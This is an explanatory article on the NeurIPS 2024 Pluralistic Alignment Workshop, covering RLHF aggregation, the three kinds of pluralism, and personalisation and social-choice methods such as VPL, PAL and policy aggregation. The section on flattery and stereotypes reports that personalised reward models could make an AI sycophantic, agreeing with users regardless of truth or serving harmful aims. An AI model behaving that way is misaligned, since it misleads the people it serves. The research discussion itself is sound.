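# The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at NeurIPS 2024

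## What was the workshop, and what problem did it address?

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop was held in Vancouver on 14 December 2024 as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The workshop addressed the problem that people hold different values, which often conflict. Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems serve people with different values and preferences, without reducing those values and preferences to a single average.

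Nine researchers organised the workshop, according to NeurIPS's page *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*. Mikhail Terekhov, Moksh Jain and Caglar Gulcehre work on machine learning. Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and He He work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Ruyuan Wan, Mitchell Gordon and Amy Zhang work on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them.

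### How one reward hides a disagreement

By 2024 the standard way to align a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that scores how good people would find an answer. They then train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to produce answers that score highly.

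The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as the gap grows. Developers pick the scores that make the comparisons they collected most probable.

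Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer short answers, 40 per cent prefer long ones, and everyone is sure of their preference. If p is the model's probability that a person prefers the short answer, the fit maximises 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.6. The short answer then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the long one. A policy that maximises the reward gives everyone short answers, because the short answer scores higher whoever is asking. A split of 51 to 49 would have the same result, even though the gap in scores would be only 0.04.

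The reward model also doesn't record that there were two groups. If every person chose the short answer six times out of ten, the result would be the same 0.41, although nobody would have much reason to complain. A comparison also records only which answer a person chose, not how much the choice mattered to them, so a mild preference in the majority can outweigh a serious need in the minority.

In practice, developers limit how far training moves the chatbot from its earlier behaviour by subtracting a penalty, weighted by β, from the reward r. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. If a chatbot began by giving short and long answers equally often, with β = 1 it would give short answers 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the odds of a short answer rise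 from 1.5 to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so 98 per cent of its answers are short. The minority therefore loses out more when developers optimise harder.

In *PAL*, one of the workshop's papers, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to an assumption that all humans share one universal preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward to many people's comparisons is already a way of aggregating their preferences, and so belongs largely to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. On that view, developers who use RLHF have adopted something like a voting rule, whether or not they thought of it as one.

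### Three kinds of pluralism

It is less obvious what a system should do instead. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Gordon and presented at the ICML machine-learning conference that summer, objects that RLHF treats variation between people as noise when it is signal. It then defines three ways a model could be pluralistic.

The paper's first version, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), illustrates them with the contested question of whether governments may moderate the social media content the public sees. Someone who puts freedom first may say no, because moderation endangers liberty. Someone who puts security first may accept moderation to counter terrorism and threats, and someone who values conformity may accept it when content endangers the state's sovereignty.

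A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply: many people object on grounds of liberty, others accept moderation to prevent terrorism, and a few think sovereignty requires it. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones.

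The result then depends on who decides which answers fall within the window. The paper suggests surveying a population, clustering the replies and requiring a minimum level of support. A badly chosen window leads to false balance, where a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, though language models at the time were poor at this.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user or operator specifies. For example, a model asked for the view of someone who puts security first defends moderation as a guard against terrorism, but it opposes moderation if the user names freedom instead. The formal definition adds an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a culture, and requires the reply M(x, a) to be consistent with a or to follow from it. Human annotators or a reward model tuned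 to the attribute can check this. Someone still has to decide which attributes to permit, and Sorensen and colleagues mention hate speech as a candidate for exclusion. A broad attribute such as "Japanese person" may also produce a stereotype, since the people it covers disagree among themselves.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives one answer at a time, each about as often as a stated population gives it. If half of a country's people rejected all moderation, 35 per cent accepted it against terrorism and 15 per cent accepted it for the sake of sovereignty, the model would produce the three answers in those proportions. This suits researchers who want to simulate a population or test a survey before running it, but it is a poor fit for a customer-service system. The model also produces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity unless developers filter them, and it is hard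 to say which population a general chatbot should match.

The example of short and long answers shows how far these aims can diverge. A model that matched the population by giving short answers to a random 60 per cent of users would satisfy only 52 per cent of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas a model that always gave short answers would satisfy 60 per cent. A steerable model that let each user choose could satisfy everyone. Steering works here because one person's long answer doesn't affect anyone else, but it can't resolve disagreement over a content-moderation policy that binds a whole country. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model could meet all three definitions, because Overton pluralism requires the full range of answers in every reply, which may conflict with giving single answers in proportion.

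The paper also proposes three kinds of benchmark, or standard test. Most benchmarks boil a model down to one number. A multi-objective benchmark reports several, for instance helpfulness and harmlessness, and places one model above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark checks whether a single model can shift on request between different weightings, say from 80 per cent security and 20 per cent freedom to the reverse. A jury-pluralistic benchmark, which draws on earlier work by Gordon, models every member of a chosen group separately and then combines their utilities u₁ to uₙ by an explicit welfare function. One family of such functions is

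w = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

where α expresses aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the function is the plain average that a utilitarian would use. As α grows, badly served people weigh more, until in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

In an invented example, a short answer is worth 1 to the 60 per cent of people who like short answers and 0.25 to the rest, while a medium-length answer is worth 0.6 to everyone. The plain average favours the short answer, by 0.70 to 0.60. At α = 1, which gives the geometric mean, the medium answer wins by 0.60 to 0.57, and as α grows without bound it wins by 0.60 to 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which α is right, but anyone who runs such a benchmark has to state a choice that RLHF leaves implicit.

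Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a philosophical objection to this arithmetic. Many value pluralists hold that values such as liberty and security are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one against the other. That position is incompatible with benchmarks that combine objectives into one number, and with most of machine learning. Even someone who accepts a common scale may doubt that two people's reported scores of 0.6 mean the same thing.

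### Whether alignment training narrows a model's answers

Sorensen and colleagues also hypothesized that current alignment techniques can make a model less distributionally pluralistic relative to internet users. A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If writers there give a certain answer to a question seven times out of ten, the training objective pushes the model to assign that answer a probability of about 0.7. Alignment training has no similar tendency to preserve proportions.

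Two studies from 2023 had already found some evidence of this. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with US opinion polls and found that the aligned versions resembled the public less than the unaligned ones did. Durmus and colleagues used surveys from many countries and found that aligned models concentrated their probability on a few of the choices, while people's answers were more spread out.

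For their own test, Sorensen and colleagues gave models from before and after alignment two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 741 questions on world issues, with human answers taken from national surveys, and the other was a personality inventory of 120 statements. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, averaged it over five versions of the prompt, and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance from the human answers. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The table shows the distances from US respondents on world issues and from a worldwide sample on personality.

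| Model | World issues, before | World issues, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, then Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA, then Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Even the unaligned models were further from American respondents than Japanese respondents were (a distance of 0.26), and in most cases alignment moved the models further away. Comparisons with Japanese and German respondents showed the same pattern. The one reversal was GPT-3 on the personality inventory. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that result because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and they could not confirm that the two available ones were the same model before and after alignment.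 Alpaca and Tulu were trained to imitate example answers, without RLHF, so the results bear on alignment training in general and cannot isolate the effect of fitting one reward.

A model's answers can differ from the public's because it favours different opinions or because its answers are less spread out. Entropy, a measure of spread, helps to distinguish the two. On world issues, the human answers had an entropy of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the country. The models' answers were more spread out than people's before alignment, at 1.19 to 1.40. Alignment reduced their entropy to below the human level, at 0.51 to 0.81, for every model except Alpaca.

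Sorensen and colleagues then shuffled the answer labels at random, which preserves the spread of each model's answers but removes the information about which answers it favors. Distances from the human answers generally rose, so the models had learned something about what people think as well as how much they differ. Yet the gap between the unaligned and aligned versions of the larger LLaMA2, measured against US respondents, was 0.16 both before and after the shuffle. Gemma's gap was also 0.16 both times. For these models, at least, alignment seems to move answers away from human ones mostly by reducing their spread.

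Sorensen and colleagues call the findings initial and ask for larger experiments across more domains. The test covers a handful of models and measures the probability of a single answer letter, which differs from the paragraphs a chatbot writes for its users. It also addresses only distributional pluralism, one of the three kinds. For Overton pluralism, they conjecture that RLHF might encourage balanced replies if raters liked them, but that raters tend to like assertive ones. Later work on a method called Spectrum Tuning supports the distributional result, and lecture slides from Stanford summarize it as finding that current post-training "often reduces distributional pluralism".

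### The programme and the papers

The workshop began at 9:00 a.m. in Vancouver, and its last item started at 4:45 p.m. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist who studies human-computer interaction, gave a *Keynote Talk* (2024). Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction and reasoning in people and machines, gave a 45-minute *Keynote Talk* in the afternoon. Seth Lazar, a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, also gave a *Keynote Talk* (2024). Its subject was the philosophical foundations for pluralistic alignment, according to Stone (2025) in *NeurIPS Keynote*, a notice from the university's MINT Lab.

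The workshop held a one-hour poster session for accepted papers in the late morning, according to NeurIPS's *Poster Session* entry, and included a *Contributed Talk* (2024) on representative social choice. The conference's page for the workshop lists authors for 42 papers, but the full programme was larger. The page omits the paper behind that talk and at least one other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

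The workshop's website now carries the call for papers of its successor at ICML (2026), so the accepted papers are a better guide to what the organisers wanted in 2024. These papers included arguments as well as experiments. *Pluralistic Alignment over Time* (Klassen et al., 2024) is a position paper on systems that make decisions over a long period. Such a system might reflect the values of different stakeholders (people or groups whose interests its decisions affect) at different times. None of the three definitions from Sorensen and colleagues covers that case, because each applies to the replies to one question.

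In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examines the idea of pluralism itself. A developer could let users adjust trivial things, such as a chatbot's tone, and advertise the product as pluralistic while a single set of values governed everything important. Kasirzadeh calls this "pluralistic value-washing" and proposes a "value card" that breaks a system's pluralism down into its components so that others can inspect them. The paper also denies that there is any single correct way to implement value pluralism, since insisting on one version as good for everybody would contradict the principle.

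## How did the papers adapt models to people who disagree?

Sorensen and colleagues objected that RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise. Some of it may well be noise, since raters can click carelessly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked how much. The workshop accepted their paper, but the figures below come from a later version, which ICML published in 2025.

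### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two collections of human judgements of chatbot answers. For MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The public versions had given only one combined verdict per pair, so the team used the individual judgements. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were contested.

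Three authors then labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 contested pairs from each collection, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting came up in 20 and 32 per cent, and an ambiguous request in 20 and 22 per cent. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt. Factual and other errors, which some raters miss or forgive, were a cause in 14 and 24 per cent. So carelessness explains some of the disagreement, but taste and interpretation explain more. Very little of it resembles the dispute between liberty and security that Sorensen and colleagues used to illustrate pluralism.

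Developers often take a majority vote among the raters before they fit a reward model, which makes a three-to-one split look unanimous. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority votes and on every individual judgement, then tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each collection. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated the two answers an average of 1.57 apart when raters agreed. The gap was still 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, although it fell to 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on every judgement shrank all the gaps but didn't help the models distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

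The proposed remedy predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a mean μ and a variance σ². If two answers' rewards differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. A larger difference, up to 1.5, means a slight preference, and anything beyond that means a strong one. Training adjusts μ and σ² until the predicted shares of these verdicts match the raters'. Two answers with similar means and large variances then represent a pair on which raters have strong but opposing preferences.

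Zhang and colleagues scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. The model with means and variances scored 0.62 and 0.58, and it picked the preferred answer as well as the ordinary one did. A variant that predicted the whole spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, though it would still misplace many pairs.

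Evaluation has the same problem, because developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. The judge in this study picked a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on, about as often as in those they agreed on (73 per cent). When raters split over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. A model with a cautious refusal policy would therefore score lower on questions where people disagree about whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such questions from general benchmarks.

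*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later tested how keeping the disagreement affects a trained model. The study appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The team then fine-tuned several models, varying the social group whose ratings they used, the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training algorithm.

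Preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and five-point scales reduced it about 22 per cent more than binary ones. For example, if majority voting lowered a toxicity score by 10 points, preserving disagreement would lower it by about 15. One plausible explanation is that when two raters in five find an answer offensive, a majority vote erases their objection. The result supports keeping minority judgements in the training data, even for a model that gives everyone the same answers, but developers can't use it to learn what a particular user wants.

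### Inferring a user's preferences from a few choices

A reward with a variance has the same gap: it can show that people will split over an answer, but not which side a given user will take. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, tries to predict exactly that. Each user first compares a few pairs of answers. A neural network called an encoder turns those comparisons, C, into a probability distribution q(z | C) over a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that stands for the user's preferences. The reward model then takes both the answer and z as inputs, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

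P(A over B, given z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, z) − r(B, z)))

Nobody tells the system what z should be. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

E[ln P(the user's choice, given z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | C). This average is high when z helps to predict what the user chose. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from moving far from p(z), a starting distribution that all users share, unless the user's choices justify the move. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the user's choices, and developers use it because the exact value would require adding up every possible z. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the method needs only one extra piece of information, namely which comparisons came from the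 same person.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so the rewards for different users can end up on very different scales, which disrupts the training of a single policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer that answer to others in the data, so every score lies between 0 and 1. This makes training easier, but the scores can't be used to tell whether one user cares more than another.

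In simulated robot tasks, such as putting a bowl where a particular user wants it, ordinary reward models averaged the users' goals or followed the majority. Policies trained with VPL succeeded more often. In a test of how to question users, choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

For their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues built datasets with simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. In another dataset, one user judges answers only by helpfulness and the other only by honesty, and a larger version adds two users with other criteria. The table gives the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly. "Reward with a spread" is distributional preference learning, an earlier method. Like Zhang and colleagues'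 remedy, it predicts a range of rewards without identifying the user.

| Test | One reward | Reward with a spread | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, contested pairs (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Helpfulness or honesty (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Helpfulness or honesty (Llama 2, 7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| Four criteria (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

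These results come from the longer paper, which was a spotlight poster at the main NeurIPS conference two days before the workshop. Some scores are near 50 because the team removed every pair on which the helpfulness user and the honesty user agreed. A model that ranks the answers the same way for both users must then be wrong about one of them on every remaining pair. VPL's lead shows that a few comparisons can identify which of two opposed types a user belongs to. How much VPL would help with real users depends on how often they disagree and how clearly they fall into types.

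The method still beat the alternatives when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers that users gave about themselves. When they reversed half, which left the answers with no information about the user, it did no worse than an ordinary reward model. Poddar and colleagues name two limits of the language experiments: the users were synthetic, and a new user had to answer questions from a fixed set. Those experiments also did not use the reward model to train a chatbot. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), released the same month as the workshop, extends the idea to the language model. A second network uses a person's comparisons to produce multipliers that adjust the language model's parameters, so the model can adapt to a new person without further training.

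### Placing users between shared prototypes

In PAL, Chen and colleagues give the hidden preferences a geometric form. They start from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each possible answer is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point in the same space, and users tend to prefer whichever answer is closer to their ideal:

P(A over B) = h(d(B)² − d(A)²)

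Here d is the distance from the user's ideal point, and h is any increasing function that turns a difference into a probability and equals one half at zero.

Finding everyone's ideal point separately would take many comparisons per person. PAL instead makes each ideal point a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Everyone's data helps train the prototypes and the function that places answers in the space, so a new user's data only has to determine that user's weights.

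Suppose the space is a line with a short answer at 0, a long one at 1, and one prototype at each end. Ana gives the short prototype a weight of 0.8 and the long one 0.2, so her ideal point is 0.2. Her squared distance is 0.04 from the short answer and 0.64 from the long one. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so his ideal point is 0.7 and his squared distances are 0.49 and 0.09. If h is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, Ana chooses the short answer 65 per cent of the time and Ben chooses the long one 60 per cent of the time. They rank the answers in opposite orders even though the prototypes and the answers' positions are the same for both. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since Ana might want a long answer to a medical question.

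Chen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear version with enough users, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows roughly with K, the number of prototypes. In an earlier analysis without prototypes, it grew with the number of dimensions in the space. The difference matters because language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the main PAL experiment on text used two prototypes.

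The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, under a new title, PAL predicted 92.8 per cent of choices by people in the training data, against 91.1 per cent for the best earlier personalised method. For new people, the figures were 91.6 and 55.3 per cent. This gain, given as "36%" in the abstract, is 36 percentage points. PAL had ten comparisons from each new person, whereas the earlier method treated all newcomers alike, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of using those comparisons. The preferences were also simple. The dataset's makers had assigned them by length, with a majority favouring longer summaries and a minority shorter ones.

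In an earlier preprint with the same title as the workshop paper, from June 2024, Chen and colleagues used Reddit summary data without a clear split of that kind and found almost no benefit from modelling several kinds of user. Accuracy was 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. They attribute this to how such datasets are made, with strict instructions and a preference for labellers who agree with the researchers. In the training portion of Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of judgements about generated images, people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person had labelled. When the team created disagreement by tinting images and inventing one group that liked red and another that liked blue, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single reward.

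Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement in their collections, so the value of a method like PAL depends heavily on how the data were gathered. PAL also can't represent anyone who falls outside the range of its prototypes. In the example above, nobody's ideal can be greater than 1, however long an answer they want. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL as building pluralism into the design of the reward model. It adds that such methods raise the normative question of what it means to align a system with "the people" if their preferences differ.

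### Letting users set the weights

If developers already know which qualities people disagree about, they can train a separate reward for each one and let the user choose the balance. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make the general case for this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, an overview without new experiments. They argue that a single reward number may be inadequate when values or stakeholders conflict, and that a vector of rewards, with one number per objective, is an alternative.

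Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, turned the idea into a training method for language models. The workshop listed the paper as *Conditioned Language Policy*, and it appeared in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2024. Training a separate model for each balance of objectives is the simplest approach, but it soon becomes expensive. Another approach is to train one model per objective and merge them afterwards. Wang and colleagues instead train a single model that takes the weight given to each objective as an input, so a user can ask for, say, 80 per cent creativity and 20 per cent safety without further training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method feeds these weights into the model's attention layers, which relate words in a text to one another.

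In experiments on two summarisation datasets, Wang and colleagues' models achieved better trade-offs between the objectives than existing approaches. The method is a form of steerable pluralism that uses numerical weights instead of a described perspective to steer the model. It works only for objectives that the developer has included, which is why Chen and colleagues call such methods "top-down". Users must also be able to specify the weights they want, whereas VPL and PAL infer preferences from choices.

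Developers commonly train a model on several objectives by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results. This can exclude a good compromise. For example, three possible answers might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for helpfulness and safety. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the balanced answer always scores 0.45, while the better of the two extreme answers scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights selects the balanced answer, even though it is the only one that scores above zero on both objectives. Alternating between the extremes would average 0.5 on both, but half of the answers would score zero for safety. A developer who keeps the rewards separate can apply a different rule, such as requiring a minimum level of safety before comparing helpfulness.

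Later work has kept the basic design but changed the training. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a single adjustable model is usually trained to maximise its average performance over possible weights. Such a model can still perform badly for some weights, so the paper proposes training on an adversarial distribution of weights instead. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* uses the same mechanism to adjust how much risk a model takes.

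### Flattery and stereotypes

A reward based on a user's past choices gives high scores to whatever that user has liked, and people sometimes like being told they are right when they are wrong. For example, VPL's tests include a simulated user who cares only about helpfulness. An accurate reward for that user ignores honesty, so a higher score in the table means a closer match to the user's preferences, even if the answers they favor are misleading.

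Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalised model could become sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth, and could adapt to users with harmful aims. They suggest that designers list topics on which the model should not personalise, use the estimated distribution of users to detect rare behaviour, and have the model switch to a more universal perspective on sensitive topics. They leave testing these ideas to future work. Detecting rare behaviour is in tension with the method's purpose, because a user with an unusual but legitimate outlook may look just as rare as a malicious one.

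VPL and PAL try to avoid stereotyping by not using demographic labels. VPL needs no personal information beyond a user's comparisons, and PAL allows each user to be a blend of prototypes, so neither has to assume that, for example, all Japanese users want the same thing. But both still predict a person's unknown preferences from other people who made similar choices. If someone's choices match a group's in eight comparisons, the methods will predict that they share the group's other preferences until more evidence comes in. Poddar and colleagues found that more comparisons made the predictions more accurate, but this requires asking users more questions.

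Zhang and colleagues' count of the causes of disagreement also lends some support to Kasirzadeh's warning about "pluralistic value-washing". Differences over length and formatting are the easiest to find in ordinary preference data, and a method could predict individual choices noticeably better by learning little else. Accuracy averaged over all comparisons would not reveal this. Developers would need to report accuracy separately for disagreements about style and about values, much as Poddar and colleagues reported results for the contested Pets pairs separately.

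## How did the papers propose to decide between conflicting stakeholders?

Personalised methods such as VPL and PAL can't help when people must live with the same decision, like how a food safety agency divides its inspections between warehouses. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) agree with the libertarian view that people should mostly choose for themselves how they use AI. They see a stronger case for deciding collectively when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when they can't easily opt out, and when the stakes justify the expense. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before its developer releases it.

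### Voting over policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explains why a system that learns people's rewards by watching them can't settle conflicts by adding up the rewards and choosing the policy with the highest total. The total depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which can't be determined from their behavior. Suppose Ana values policy X at 3 and policy Y at 0, while Ben values X at 0 and Y at 2. X wins by 3 to 2. If Ben's numbers were twice as large, Y would win by 4 to 3, yet Ben would behave the same way, because doubling all his rewards doesn't change which policy is best for him.

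Voting rules avoid the problem because they use only the order of each person's preferences. Under the Borda count, for example, an option earns a point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. But voting rules are hard to apply to policies because there are so many of them. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, so 243 situations with six possible actions in each allow about 10^189 policies, not counting those that choose actions at random.

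Alamdari and colleagues score policies by measuring volume instead of counting policies. They describe each policy by how often it would lead to each combination of situation and action. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid called the state-action occupancy polytope. A stakeholder's score for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that the stakeholder doesn't prefer to it. A score of 0.9 means that the policy is at least as good for that stakeholder as 90 per cent of all possible policies. Multiplying the stakeholder's rewards by ten doesn't change the score.

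Several voting rules can then be used to choose a policy. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total score. Approval voting counts the people whose score for a policy passes a threshold, such as 0.9. Max-quantile fairness maximises the lowest score. The proportional veto core protects groups by letting them block a policy. For example, 60 per cent of people can block a proposed policy if they all prefer the same 40 per cent of policies (or slightly more) to it.

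The main theorem is that some policy gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 0.37, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the solid's centre of mass. Each person's rewards define a flat cut through that point, with worse policies on one side and better ones on the other, and the mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that each side of such a cut holds at least 1/e of the volume. The central policy does not depend on what people want, so the algorithm then searches for one with a higher minimum score.

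Alamdari and colleagues also simulated an inspector who could visit one of five warehouses at a time, with different people caring about different warehouses. The table shows averages over ten random versions of the simulation. They rescaled each person's outcome so that 0 was the outcome under the worst possible policy for that person and 1 was the outcome under the best. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone fares equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the outcomes.

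| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximising total reward almost ignored one person. The voting rules did much better, but the simulation gave people penalties on very different scales, which puts a rule that uses raw rewards at a disadvantage. The comparison doesn't include the simple alternative of rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

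Scores based on rank, like the comparisons used in RLHF, don't record how much a decision matters to each person. Alamdari and colleagues would answer that nobody has a reliable common scale for this, but people weigh one patient's needs against another's all the time when setting hospital priorities.

The scores also depend on how a programmer lists the options. Suppose there is only one situation, in which Ana wants action A and Ben wants action B. Max-quantile fairness chooses each action half the time. If the programmer enters A twice under different names, a larger share of the possible policies favours A, and the rule chooses A about 71 per cent of the time, although nobody's wishes have changed.

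Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model would require far more. People might also misreport their preferences to get a better result, as they can under any reasonable voting rule. The researchers argue that cheating would be hard if the system inferred preferences from behaviour, because people would have to act against their own interests in just the right way, but they didn't test this.

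*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more generally that when values conflict, there are usually many policies that can't be changed to benefit one person without making another worse off. Choosing among them requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human judgement. In the simulation with ten people, the Borda count did better on Nash welfare and max-quantile fairness did better on equality, so someone still has to decide which of the two measures matters more.

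### What a sample can reveal about a population

*Policy Aggregation* assumes that the system already knows what everyone wants. In practice, developers ask only some people about some questions. In *Representative Social Choice*, the paper behind the workshop's contributed talk, Qiu (2024) works out when their answers are enough. Each observation pairs a randomly drawn person with a randomly drawn issue, and more important issues are drawn more often. The system must then choose among candidates, each a set of positions on all the issues. For a language model, the candidates are all the policies that training could produce.

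Qiu first considers yes-or-no issues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's rate of agreement with the sample is within ε of its rate of agreement with the whole population, provided that the number of observations n satisfies

n ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (ln V + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

where c is a constant and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It is the largest number of issues on which they cover every possible combination of answers. Two parties with fixed and differing manifestos have a V of 1, since two manifestos can't cover the four combinations of answers to two questions. If candidates can take any position on each of 1,000 issues, V is 1,000. Flexible candidates need more data because one of them may match the sampled opinions by luck, much as a politician can tailor a message to the few issues that come up in a debate.

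The candidate with the most support in the sample is therefore within 2ε of the best one available. If ε is 0.02 and the best candidate would agree with 70 per cent of the population's opinions, the chosen one will agree with at least 66 per cent. The formula doesn't include the size of the population. The theorem shows how the required sample grows, but because it gives no value for c, a developer can't use it to calculate how many raters to hire.

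The guarantee also depends on random sampling. People who sign up for online rating work are not a random sample of the public, and collecting more ratings from them wouldn't fix that. Even a perfect sample would only reproduce the majority's view.

With three or more outcomes, a majority may not even have a consistent view. Suppose one voter ranks the outcomes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two voters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow built on this kind of conflict to prove that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu proves a version for samples. No method can satisfy all of these conditions, each with near certainty as the sample grows:

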